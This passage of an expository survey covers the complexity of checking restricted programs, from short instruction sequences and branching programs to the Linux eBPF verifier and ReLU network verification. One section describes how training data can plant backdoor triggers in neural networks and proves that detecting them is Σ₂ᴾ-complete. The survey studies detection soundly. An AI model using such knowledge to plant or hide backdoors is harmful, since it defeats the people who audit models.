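An excess that grows only like the logarithm of n is tractable for good sequences. If m is log₂ n, then 2^(6m) is n^6, which is polynomial but impractical, since for 1,024 inputs it is the same 10^18 as in the table. For limits between logarithms and powers, such as (log₂ n)², the algorithm takes more than polynomial time but far less than 2^n, and the reduction no longer works because it would need too many registers.

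The argument that the exponential dependence on m is necessary used to rely on the exponential time hypothesis. For 3-SAT formulas whose length is proportional to the number of variables, the reduction produces programs whose excess is also proportional to that number. A checker that took 2^(o(m)) times a polynomial in n, where o(m) grows more slowly than m, would therefore solve those formulas in less than exponential time. A standard lemma extends this to all 3-SAT formulas. The hypothesis rules out such a checker, so under it the exponent had to grow at least in proportion to m.

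This argument relied on the hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. If P ≠ NP, a weaker conclusion still holds, namely that no checker takes time polynomial in both n and m, because such a checker would solve a co-NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The new 3-SAT algorithms also improve on brute force, at least in theory. A 3-SAT formula can describe a run of any instruction sequence and require the answer to be wrong. Its variables represent the inputs, whether each instruction executes, and the register contents after each write. Their number is proportional to n + m, so the algorithms find a counterexample, or prove that none exists, in 2^(o(n + m)) steps. They do not directly give a checker whose exponent depends on m alone, because the formula also grows with n. By Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's algorithm brings no speed-up in practice.

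### Programs with the full instruction set

Bergstra and Middelburg left open whether their fast check for small excess also works without the restriction to good sequences. Their paper appeared in a journal in January 2020, and no later answer has been found. No title in the University of Amsterdam's list of Middelburg's work (to 2026) or in dblp's bibliography *Jan A. Bergstra* (to 2025) suggests a follow-up. An answer could still be in a paper on another subject or in someone else's work.

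Auxiliary registers cause difficulty because they can connect tests, as repeated reads do. A test of aux1 depends on what the program did earlier, so a backward pass cannot treat both outcomes as possible. Such registers can affect the output even when the excess is small. With only two extra instructions, a program can replace every "set out to 1" with "set aux1 to 1" and copy aux1 to the output at the end. The algorithm would only have to try both values of aux1 in this example, but a general proof would have to show that a small excess always limits the number of auxiliary bits that matter, or handle them another way.

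For some functions the restriction is unnecessary. The shortest program for the function that always outputs 0 is a single stop. A program with excess m has m + 1 instructions, at least one of which is a stop, so it can read at most m input registers. Testing it on every setting of those registers takes at most 2^m runs, whatever instructions it contains. This case is easy because the shortest program reads nothing, so it gives little guidance about functions that depend on all their inputs.

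### Other functions

Bergstra and Middelburg expect similar results for many other functions, though proving them may take considerable effort. Some follow immediately, because swapping a program's positive and negative tests of an input bit, such as in3, has the same effect as inverting that bit. The results therefore also hold for any function that tests whether the input differs from one fixed pattern of bits. The non-zeroness test is the case where the pattern is all zeros.

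The hardness result should extend to many other functions, because little in the reduction is specific to the non-zeroness test. The reduction needs a correct program for the function, a formula and a few instructions that flip the answer. The correct program must be close to the minimum length, since the excess is measured from there. Parity meets this condition if the allowance is generous, even though its minimum is unknown. Bergstra and Middelburg's parity program with an auxiliary register has 2n + 3 instructions, and every parity program must contain at least n tests, so theirs is at most n + 3 instructions above the minimum. By the same reduction, checking parity programs is co-NP-complete for any allowance qn with q above 1.

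There is less reason to expect the fast checks to carry over to parity. The algorithm for good sequences works because the program has exactly the minimum length, few registers are repeated, and a single 1 settles the answer. The last condition does not hold for parity. The known parity program without auxiliary registers also reads every register twice except the first. If that program is close to the shortest, about n registers are repeated even when the excess length is small, and trying all their settings is almost the same as trying every input. A fast checker for parity would need a different method, such as following the two routes for odd and even counts of 1s through the program.

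Research on circuits gives some support for this optimism. Carmosino and colleagues studied how to decide whether a function extends a given function f to more inputs with the fewest possible extra gates. Their fixed-parameter algorithm is efficient if the smallest circuits for f grow linearly with the number of inputs, are few and easy to list, and use each intermediate result only a bounded number of times. Parity meets all three conditions. A complete description of the smallest circuits thus led to a fast algorithm for a function quite unlike the non-zeroness test. However, the algorithm solves a different problem from checking a given circuit, and it depends on a description that nobody has for most functions.

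## Other restricted kinds of program

Bergstra and Middelburg wrote that they knew of no earlier work on restrictions that make correctness quick to check, for programs or for Boolean circuits. But researchers had studied closely related problems since at least the 1970s. Much of this work concerns *equivalence*, which means deciding whether two programs give the same output on every input. If one program serves as the specification, this is a correctness problem.

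### Programs that multiply and divide

*On the Complexity of Simple Arithmetic Expressions* (Ibarra, Leininger and Moran, 1982) studies programs with a single variable x, which starts as any whole number from 0 up. Each instruction multiplies x by a constant, or divides it by a constant and drops the remainder.

Two such programs can look different and still be equivalent. For example, a program that multiplies by 3, halves, doubles and then divides by 3 is equivalent to one that only halves and then doubles. Both return an even input unchanged and reduce an odd input by one.

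The paper calls a program *canonical* if multiplications and divisions alternate and no multiplier, except one at the end, shares a factor with any divisor. The two-instruction program above is canonical and the four-instruction one is not. The paper proves that two canonical programs are equivalent only if they are identical, so a checker can compare their texts. If every divisor is a power of 2, cancelling common factors puts any program into canonical form, so equivalence is quick to decide for these programs. The paper leaves the case of arbitrary divisors open.

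The problem becomes harder if only inputs below some limit count. Ibarra and colleagues proved that deciding whether two programs differ is then NP-complete, even if 2 is the only divisor. They treat the n binary digits of the input x as the truth values of a formula's variables. Multiplying x by a large constant adds up many shifted copies of x, so one long number can hold a separate sum for each condition in the formula. The resulting program outputs an odd number for some input below 2^n exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A second program also halves and then doubles the result, which changes only odd outputs, so below 2^n the two programs differ exactly on the inputs that satisfy the formula. Without the limit, the programs may also differ on larger inputs, which do not correspond to truth values, so the answer need not depend on the formula.

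The problem is hard even without any limit if a program can also replace x with its remainder after division by a power of 2. The program can then begin by discarding all but the last n binary digits, and end by taking the remainder after division by 2, which turns odd outputs into 1 and even outputs into 0. Deciding whether a single program ever outputs a nonzero value is therefore NP-complete. The opposite question is whether the program correctly computes the function that is always 0, which is a correctness problem of the kind that Bergstra and Middelburg defined decades later.

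A second variable also makes equivalence hard. In *The Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Simple Loop-Free Programs*, Ibarra and Leininger (1982) found that equivalence is NP-hard for programs that can only double x, halve x and add y to x.

### Simple loops

In a *loop program*, the instruction "do x" repeats a block of instructions x times. The number of repetitions is fixed when the loop starts, so the program always stops. From their result on limited inputs, Ibarra and colleagues concluded that deciding whether two such programs differ is NP-complete, even if the programs have only one input variable, three intermediate variables and no nested loops.

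Some of this research was explicitly about correctness. *The equivalence problem and correctness formulas for a simple class of programs* (Ibarra and Rosier, 1984) describes an earlier proof system for loop programs without nested loops. The system's specifications are written in *Presburger arithmetic*, which covers addition and comparison of whole numbers but not multiplication. An algorithm can always decide whether one of these programs meets such a specification.

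Programs in this class can also be allowed the instruction "if x = 0, set x to c", where c is a constant, and they still compute exactly the functions that Presburger arithmetic can describe. If the added instruction is "if x = 0, set x to y + 1" instead, equivalence becomes undecidable.

### Branching programs

A *branching program* is a diagram of tests. Each test reads one input bit and has two arrows, one for 0 and one for 1, each leading to another test or a final answer. The good instruction sequences of Bergstra and Middelburg are branching programs written as lists, with jumps in place of arrows.

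Deciding whether a branching program always outputs 0 is co-NP-complete, even if no run reads a bit more than twice. The hardness can be shown by building a program from a 3-SAT formula, with a separate input bit for every occurrence of a variable. The program first reads all the bits to check that the copies of each variable agree, then reads them again to check that every condition in the formula is true. It therefore always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

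A branching program is read-once if no route through the diagram tests the same bit twice. This is less strict than the rule for read-once instruction sequences, because several tests may use the same bit if they lie on different routes. For example, the parity program without auxiliary registers has two tests for most registers, but each run reaches only one of them. Every route through a read-once diagram has an input that follows it, so the backward pass that checks read-once instruction sequences works here too. A checker can therefore decide in polynomial time whether a read-once branching program of any length computes the non-zeroness test.

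In 1980, Manuel Blum, Ashok Chandra and Mark Wegman published an efficient randomised test for comparing two read-once branching programs. It replaces the input bits with random numbers. A node that tests x then has the value (1 − x)a + xb, where a and b are the values at the ends of its 0 arrow and its 1 arrow. A non-zeroness program that reads in1 first has the value (1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁, and one that reads in2 first has (1 − x₂)x₁ + x₂. Both equal x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is −7 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5. For parity, the value is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is −22 for the same numbers, so the test distinguishes the two functions.

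Equivalent read-once programs always have the same value. Programs that are not equivalent can agree by chance, but doing the arithmetic modulo a prime above 2n keeps the probability of this below one half, and thirty repetitions reduce it to less than one in a billion. The method fails for programs that read a bit twice, because a second test of x can produce x · x, which equals x when x is 0 or 1 but equals 9 when x is 3.

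Restricting the order of the tests allows an exact comparison. In an *ordered diagram*, every route reads the bits in the same order, though it may skip some. Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that two simplifications lead to a unique smallest diagram for each function and order:

- If both arrows of a test lead to the same place, remove the test.
- If two tests read the same bit and their arrows lead to the same places, merge them.

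A checker simplifies the candidate and compares the result with the diagram for the specified function. That diagram is a chain of n tests for non-zeroness and has 2n − 1 tests for parity, or 127 for 64 inputs. Parity programs that test their inputs in one fixed order are therefore easy to check, even though the minimum length of a parity program is unknown.

Fixing the order of the tests can make a diagram much larger. A diagram that decides whether two 32-bit numbers are equal needs only 96 tests if it reads them in pairs, one bit from each number at a time. If it reads the whole first number before the second, it has to distinguish more than four billion possible values of the first number. For multiplication, Bryant proved that an ordered diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n in every order, whereas a circuit that follows the school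 method needs a number of gates proportional only to n².

Some functions have a small read-once branching program but no small ordered diagram. One of them counts the 1s in the input and outputs the bit whose position equals that count. Its read-once program is small because different paths can read the bits in different orders.

Similar results exist for *program schemas*, programs whose expressions are left as unspecified symbols. In *Equivalence of Linear, Free, Liberal, Structured Program Schemas is Decidable*, Laurence, Danicic and colleagues gave a polynomial-time equivalence test for a class of schemas in which, among other conditions, no symbol appears more than once.

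### Restricted formulas

The formulas in most SAT problems are lists of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins variables and negated variables, together called *literals*, with "or". Deciding satisfiability is NP-complete with three literals per clause but takes linear time with two. The clause "a or b" means that if either variable is false, the other must be true. A checker can follow these implications, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when they lead from some variable to its negation and back.

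In a *Horn formula*, a clause can have any length but at most one literal without a negation. Each clause is a fact such as "c", a rule such as "if a and b, then c", or a prohibition such as "not both a and b". The checker starts with every variable false and makes a variable true only when a fact or rule requires it. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the resulting assignment breaks a prohibition.

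The restrictions that make these classes fast to check also limit what they can express, and neither class can express the non-zeroness test for three or more inputs. If two assignments of the inputs satisfy a Horn formula, so does the assignment that has a 1 only where both of them do. The assignments 10 and 01 both pass the test, but combining them in this way gives 00, which fails. Horn formulas therefore cannot express the test even for two inputs. Two-literal formulas can express it for two inputs, as "in1 or in2", but not for three or more.

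### How many tests are enough

Another way to use a restriction is to choose a small set of inputs such that every incorrect program in the class fails on at least one of them. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) examines how many tests it takes to prove programs in several classes correct. Even in very restricted classes, it is not nearly enough to meet the *coverage* criteria common in software testing, such as running every statement, branch and path at least once.

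For example, suppose a one-line program should compute 2x but computes x · x. The input 2 runs the program's only statement and only path, and the answer, 4, is correct. The input 3 would reveal the error. If the checker knows that a program computes ax + b for some constants a and b, testing any two different inputs is enough, because two points determine a straight line.

### What the fast classes share

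Some of these restrictions leave few ways to write each function. Canonical arithmetic programs, ordered diagrams for a given order and shortest non-zeroness programs all have a known form, so the checker compares the candidate with that form. For read-once programs and two-literal or Horn formulas, a checker can instead combine small local steps without missing a dependence between distant parts. The hardness proofs rely on such dependences, like those that repeated reads create in instruction sequences.

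These results contradict the broader of the two novelty claims. Bergstra and Middelburg note that deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable means checking it against the function that is always 0. A Horn formula is a restricted circuit, and the polynomial-time algorithm for deciding its satisfiability is decades older than their paper. Ordered diagrams have also been used to check circuit designs against specifications since the 1980s.

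Their more specific results appear new. None of the older work described here compares a program's length with that of the shortest correct program, lists all the shortest programs for a function, or relates the cost of checking to excess length.

### A verifier in everyday use

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, routinely checks restricted programs. Its *eBPF* system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or leak data, so a component called the *verifier* checks each one before it runs.

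The verifier checks safety but not full correctness. According to the eBPF Docs' *Verifier* page, a program must stop within a reasonable time and must not read arbitrary or uninitialised memory, among many other rules. These rules do not cover the program's purpose, so a filter that should block port 23 but blocks port 22 can pass.

To check the rules, the verifier follows the paths through a program and records the range of values each register could hold. If a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier continues with two cases, 10 to 20 and 21 to 30. The verifier skips a case if it has already accepted a more general one at the same instruction, according to the Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier* document.

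The permitted forms have grown considerably:

| Linux version | Length and loops |
|---|---|
| Before 5.2 | About 4,000 instructions per program and 128,000 during analysis, no loops |
| 5.2 | One million for both limits |
| 5.3 | Loops that provably end, which the verifier follows through every iteration |
| 5.17 | A built-in function that repeats a block up to about 8 million times, without a check of each iteration |
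| 6.4 | Iterators, for which the verifier checks two states instead of every iteration |

In 2023, the kernel still enforced the old limit of 4,096 instructions for users without special privileges (*Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, 2023). Before version 5.3, the kernel also banned loops, so programmers had the compiler write out every iteration, which made programs longer (*Loops in BPF*, eBPF Docs).

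The Linux eBPF verifier's limit on how many instructions it examines matters more than the length of the program. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, measured how many instructions the verifier in version 7.1-rc1 examined. For a short loop with K iterations, it examined 3K + 13 instructions, so 350,000 iterations exceeded the limit of one million. For a series of branches, it examined 24,584 instructions with 12 branches and 393,224 with 16, and exceeded the limit with 18. The number of paths doubled with each branch, and the branches were designed so that the verifier could not merge any paths.

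In both experiments, the code that took so much work to check could never run, but the verifier did not detect this. It tracked the same register in several ways and did not always detect when the results contradicted each other, for example when one record put the value between 0 and 10 and another put it at exactly 15. The verifier also rejected five safe test programs because their unreachable code contained forbidden operations. Vishwanathan and colleagues added a quick check for these contradictions. With it, the verifier accepted all five programs, and checking the loop and the branches took only ten instructions at every size.

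Ordinary loops, where they are allowed, still take a lot of work to check. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a method that works out a loop counter's full range in advance, so the verifier can finish checking a simple loop of 1,000 iterations in two visits. The method more than halved the number of instructions examined for 89 of 382 complex programs. But out of 6,705 programs in the whole test set, it rejected 38 that the existing verifier had accepted.

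Another approach supplies a proof with the program, so that the kernel only has to check the proof. *Keel* (2026) reports that earlier projects of this kind let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it had rejected. But the kernel's proof checker had 13 previously unknown bugs, some of which could let unsafe programs through. Keel replaces it with a formally verified checker.

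## Checking a single pass through a neural network

A *reachability query* asks whether some input in a given region makes a network's output land in a given bad region. Linear inequalities describe both regions, for example "the speed is between 0 and 5" and "the braking command is at least 3.5". Any such input is a counterexample. If none exists, the network is safe on the whole input region for a single pass. For ReLU networks, the query is NP-complete.

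Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that reachability in neural networks is NP-complete, when they introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but repaired gaps in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, extended the proof of NP membership to networks with any piecewise linear activation function.

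### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof builds a network from a logical formula. If all values are 0 or 1, a few ReLU units can do the work of logic gates:

- "Not a" is 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise.
- "All n clauses are true" is ReLU(c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)), where c₁ to cₙ are the values of the clauses.

Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true when exactly one variable is true. The network is:

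- c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- c₂ = 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1)
- y = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1)

For a = 1 and b = 0, both clauses and y equal 1. For a = b = 1, the second clause and y equal 0. As long as the inputs are 0 or 1, y can reach 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

But the inputs of a network can be any real numbers. At a = b = 0.5, every clause with two or more literals has the value 1, because its literals add up to at least 1. If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b", no truth assignment satisfies the formula, but the network still outputs 1 at a = b = 0.5. The query's input region cannot exclude such points, because a region described by linear inequalities that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them.

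Katz and colleagues tried to solve this with an extra output for each input x, namely ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for some small ε. They required it to be at most ε, which was meant to keep x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. At x = 0.5, for example, the extra output is 0. Their replacement is

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

the distance between x and ½, minus ½. It is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The complete query asks whether y can be 1 while z is 0 for every input. (Katz and colleagues also published a repair of their own.) A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m + 1 ReLU units, so the translation is fast.

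Simpler networks are no easier to check in general. Sälzer and Lange proved that the query remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. The example can be rearranged to show why. Consider the output

v = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1) − z_a − z_b,

where z_a and z_b are the values of z for the two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, none of the four terms can make v negative. So v is 0 exactly when both inputs are 0 or 1 and both clauses are true, and all the ReLU units are now in one layer. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

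### One linear program for each pattern

To show that the query belongs to NP, we need a short proof for every yes answer. The obvious proof is a suitable input, since anyone can check it by running the network. Katz and colleagues used this argument, but they did not show that there is always a suitable input with few enough digits to write down.

Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern of the ReLU units instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the query becomes a *linear program*, a system of linear equations and inequalities with real unknowns, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

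For example, can the braking network from the first section give a command of at least 2.5 at a speed of at most 1.8? Its two neurons are h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and its command is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose h₁ is on and h₂ is off. The linear program is then:

- 2x − 1 ≥ 0, because h₁ is on
- x − 2 ≤ 0, because h₂ is off
- x ≤ 1.8, the input region
- 2x − 1 ≥ 2.5, the output region

A speed of 1.75 satisfies all four, so the answer is yes. The pattern "on, off" is enough to prove it. This also closes the gap in the original argument, because a linear program that has a solution always has one with a reasonable number of digits.

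A no answer requires more work, since the checker has to rule out every pattern. But there may be many units it doesn't need to guess. If the speed is between 1 and 5, then 2x − 1 is between 1 and 9, so h₁ is always on. Only h₂ can be either on or off, which leaves two linear programs instead of four. A unit like h₂ is called an *unstable neuron*.

Checking a query with k unstable neurons requires solving at most 2^k linear programs, each of polynomial size. The query is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, just as checking good instruction sequences is fixed-parameter tractable in the excess length. At a thousand linear programs per second, a query with 20 unstable neurons takes up to 17 minutes, and one with 60 takes up to 36 million years.

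The count depends on how tight the bounds are. Suppose a third neuron computes max(0, h₁ − 2h₂ − 1), and the speed is between 2 and 5. The sum inside this neuron is always 2, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same speed and their changes cancel out. But if we use only the separate ranges of h₁ (3 to 9) and h₂ (0 to 3), the sum could be between −4 and 8, so the neuron looks unstable.

Repeated reads cause the same difficulty in instruction sequences. If each input could vary independently, and every input and neuron fed into only one neuron of the next layer, a single pass through the network would give the exact range of every neuron and of the output, however many neurons were unstable. But in ordinary trained networks, each input usually feeds into every neuron of the first layer.

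*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes the number of unstable neurons, k, as the quantity that governs complete verifiers in practice, and lists its effect on complexity as an open problem. Complete verifiers are tools that always find a proof or a counterexample given enough time. For a single pass, a bound of 2^k is easy to prove, but nobody knows how far it can be improved. The reduction from 3-SAT needs only a few neurons per variable and clause, so the exponential time hypothesis would have ruled out an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The hypothesis has since been refuted, so this argument no longer holds.

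### Narrow networks

The *width* of a network is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. The network built from a formula is wide, since it has two neurons for each variable. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, investigated whether deep, narrow networks are easier to check. They studied networks with a single input between 0 and 1, and obtained different results for arbitrary inputs and for inputs that encode a truth assignment:

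| Width | Only inputs that encode truth values | Any input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

With one neuron per layer, each layer multiplies a single number by a constant, adds another constant and replaces any negative result with 0. As the input increases, the network's output either never falls or never rises. Each layer therefore adds at most one bend, so a network with L hidden layers has at most L + 1 straight pieces, which a checker can go through one by one.

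With three neurons per layer, one number can encode a whole truth assignment. Bournez and colleagues write the assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. If a is true and b is false, the input is 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. No valid input lies between ½ and ¾, so the network can read the first digit by computing a function that is 1 up to ½, rises in a straight line to 3 at ¾, and stays there. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump.

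The network then multiplies the number by 4, subtracts the digit it has just read, and attaches that digit at the other end. This turns 7/16 into 13/16, which is 0.31 in base 4, and after the second digit the number is 7/16 again, so the network can go through all the variables again for the next clause. A second number, p, records which clauses are true. At the start of each clause, the network sets p to ¾ plus a quarter of its old value. It subtracts ¾ when it finds the clause's first true literal. At the end, p is 0 if and only if every clause is true.

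For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" and the input 7/16, p goes to ¾ and back to 0 twice, so the output is 0. If both variables are true, the input is 5/16. The first clause brings p back to 0, but the second leaves it at ¾. The network needs three neurons per layer, two to carry the numbers and one to do calculations. Its depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

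An input such as 0.6 encodes nothing, so a query over the whole interval could find a false solution there. To prevent this, Bournez and colleagues apply the same small piece of network n times. Ideally, each application removes the number's first base-4 digit if that digit is 1 or 3, and otherwise outputs 1. The input 7/16 becomes 3/4 and then 0, while 0.6 becomes 1 and stays there. After n rounds, only the 2^n valid inputs give 0.

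This ideal version has jumps, so the network has to use steep slopes instead. These slopes create some false zeros near shorter encodings, and another part of the construction corrects them. A fourth neuron carries the result of the test to the end. It is unknown whether three neurons could be enough. *Iterated Narrow Networks* obtains the same width-4 result in a different way, starting from a network that simulates a Turing machine when it runs in a loop.

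Limiting the width to a small number above 3 therefore does not make checking easy. But in the proof, all the difficulty comes from the digits of one number. Each variable takes up two bits, so a 64-bit input can hold at most 32 variables, and the steep slopes require even longer numbers. The result does not apply to networks with fixed precision.

### Few inputs and few layers

Many controllers read only a few numbers, such as a speed and a distance, and these are easier to check because most on/off patterns never occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A hundred neurons have about 10^30 conceivable patterns, but a hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, and checking each region takes one linear program.

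Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe the general method. It divides the input space into regions for the first hidden layer, then divides each region again for the next layer, and so on. Within each final region the network is linear. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, the time is about n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer. That is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent grows quickly:

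| Inputs | Hidden layers of 100 neurons | n^((ℓ−1)d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 3 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 1 | 10^10 |
| 5 | 3 | 10^30 |

A fixed-parameter algorithm would be better, but Froese and colleagues proved that one is unlikely to exist. For every ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever gives a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding k people who all know each other. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, and that the classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain even harder problems.

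For networks with one hidden layer, the proof starts with people divided into k groups. The question is whether we can pick one person from each group so that all of them know each other. The network has one input per group, and the value of that input says who is picked. Suppose the people in one group have the numbers 1 and 2, and those in another have 4 and 8. Only 1 and 8 know each other, and so do 2 and 4. The output is a sum of narrow spikes, each with a height of 1:

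- The first input causes a spike at 1 and at 2.
- The second input causes a spike at 4 and at 8.
- The sum of the inputs causes a spike at 9 and at 6, the totals for the two pairs who know each other.

The inputs 1 and 8 hit three spikes, so the output is 3. The inputs 1 and 4, which add up to 5, hit only two. Froese and colleagues choose the numbers so that no two pairs have the same total. Each spike takes three neurons. With k groups, the inputs can hit at most one spike for each group and one for each pair of groups, and the output reaches this maximum only if k suitable people exist. Because the network has only k inputs, however many neurons it has, a fixed-parameter algorithm for the network would also solve the problem about people.

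Froese and colleagues also showed that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers. They concluded that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method. The hypothesis was refuted a month after their paper appeared, so this conclusion no longer has a proof. The W-hardness results still hold because they do not use the hypothesis. But the hypothesis was one reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms, and that belief now has less support.

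If the number of layers may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with one input, which is consistent with the results on narrow networks. A small controller with two inputs and one hidden layer is easy to check exactly, but having only few inputs or only few layers is not enough to make checking easy.

### Other questions about the same network

Reachability concerns one input at a time, but some safety and security properties are more complicated. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies such properties by how they combine "some" and "all". A question of the form "is there a p such that every x is good?" belongs to the class Σ₂ᴾ. If the answer is yes, p is a short proof of it, but checking that proof can itself be co-NP-complete. Questions with "all" first and "some" second belong to the class Π₂ᴾ. Both classes include NP and co-NP.

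| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can a bad output occur? | some input | NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when a given input rises? | all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger force a chosen answer? | some trigger, all inputs | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can a small change to any input alter the answer? | all inputs, some change | in Π₂ᴾ, hardness open |
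| Can errors in the weights cause a bad output? | some weights, some input | ∃ℝ-complete |

A checker can answer questions about pairs of inputs by using two copies of the network. To find out whether a braking command ever falls as the speed rises, it gives one copy a speed x and the other a speed x′ ≥ x, then checks whether the first copy's command can exceed the second's. This is a reachability query on a network twice the size, so existing verifiers can handle it.

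Checking that the output does not depend on secret inputs also needs only two copies, but Wurm considers the exact property too strict for trained networks. If the secret was correlated with anything in the training data, the output will probably depend on it a little. It would be more useful to know whether two groups of inputs give nearly the same set of outputs. This problem is in Π₂ᴾ because it asks whether, for every input in one group, there is an input in the other with a similar output. Wurm suspects that it is Π₂ᴾ-complete but has no proof.

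#### Backdoors

A *backdoor* makes a network misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Anyone who supplies training data can try to plant a backdoor. To detect one, a checker has to find a trigger that works whatever the rest of the input is.

Wurm proved that this is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if each value in the trigger comes from a finite list, such as the possible brightness levels of a pixel. The proof uses a network that counts how many clauses of a formula are true and gives the attacker's answer whenever at least one is false. A trigger therefore exists exactly when some setting of the variables it controls leaves the formula unsatisfiable. For example, if the formula is "(u or v) and (u or not v)" and the trigger sets u, then 0 is a trigger because one of the clauses is false for either value of v, but 1 is not because it makes both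 clauses true.

Therefore, no method can reliably detect backdoors with a polynomial number of ordinary verification queries, unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. The search over possible triggers adds difficulty beyond that of ordinary verification.

Some detection methods simplify this search by letting the trigger take any real values. Wurm shows that this can change the answer. In the network from the proof, setting an input to ½ makes both "u" and "not u" false, which is impossible when the input is 0 or 1. For the formula "u or not u or u", which is always true, the simplified search finds a trigger at ½, although neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. Wurm suggests that this may be why such methods sometimes find triggers that nobody planted. But the example is artificial, and Wurm did not test this explanation on trained networks. It is an open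 question whether the version with real values is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

#### Small changes to every input

A *universal perturbation* is one fixed change that makes a network misclassify most inputs. Wurm instead studies networks that are not robust anywhere, meaning that every input has some small change that alters its classification. The change may differ from input to input. Requiring a single change to work for every input would reverse the order of "all" and "some", giving the question the same form as the one about backdoors. Asking about most inputs would require counting, which Wurm's classification does not cover.

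#### Errors in the weights

The last row of the table concerns hardware faults. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and analog chips store weights only approximately. Suppose a small network computes y = w₂w₁x. The output is linear in x if the weights are known, but if the weights can vary too, the formula multiplies unknowns together and linear programs no longer apply.

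Wurm proved that the question is then complete for ∃ℝ (the "existential theory of the reals"), the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and may be larger. The result holds even for networks without activation functions, for which an ordinary reachability query is a single linear program. More accurate weights do not make the problem easier, because it stays equally hard when the permitted errors shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as in image-processing networks that apply the same filter across an image. If each weight appears only once and has an independent error range, the complexity is unknown.

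#### Approximate answers

A rough estimate of the worst output can also be hard to get. Bournez and colleagues built a narrow network that takes a truth assignment for a formula as input and outputs the number of clauses that assignment makes false. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes nearly an eighth of the clauses false. For a formula with 800 clauses, this means distinguishing a minimum output of 0 from one of nearly 100. An algorithm that always came within 45 of the true minimum could do this.

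### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth functions such as the *sigmoid*, e^x/(e^x + 1), or the similar tanh, instead of ReLU. Their neurons are never simply on or off, so a checker cannot guess an on/off pattern and then solve a linear program.

An old problem in logic determines whether any algorithm can always answer exact queries about such networks. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. In the 1950s, he asked whether this is still true if the statements may also use the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm for deciding these statements would give one for verifying networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, and vice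 versa. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the algorithm Tarski asked about exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

The difficulty comes from exact equality. If the bad region starts at exactly 3, a checker may have to decide whether an expression with many exponentials equals 3 or is very slightly less. Calculating more digits can reveal a difference but cannot prove equality.

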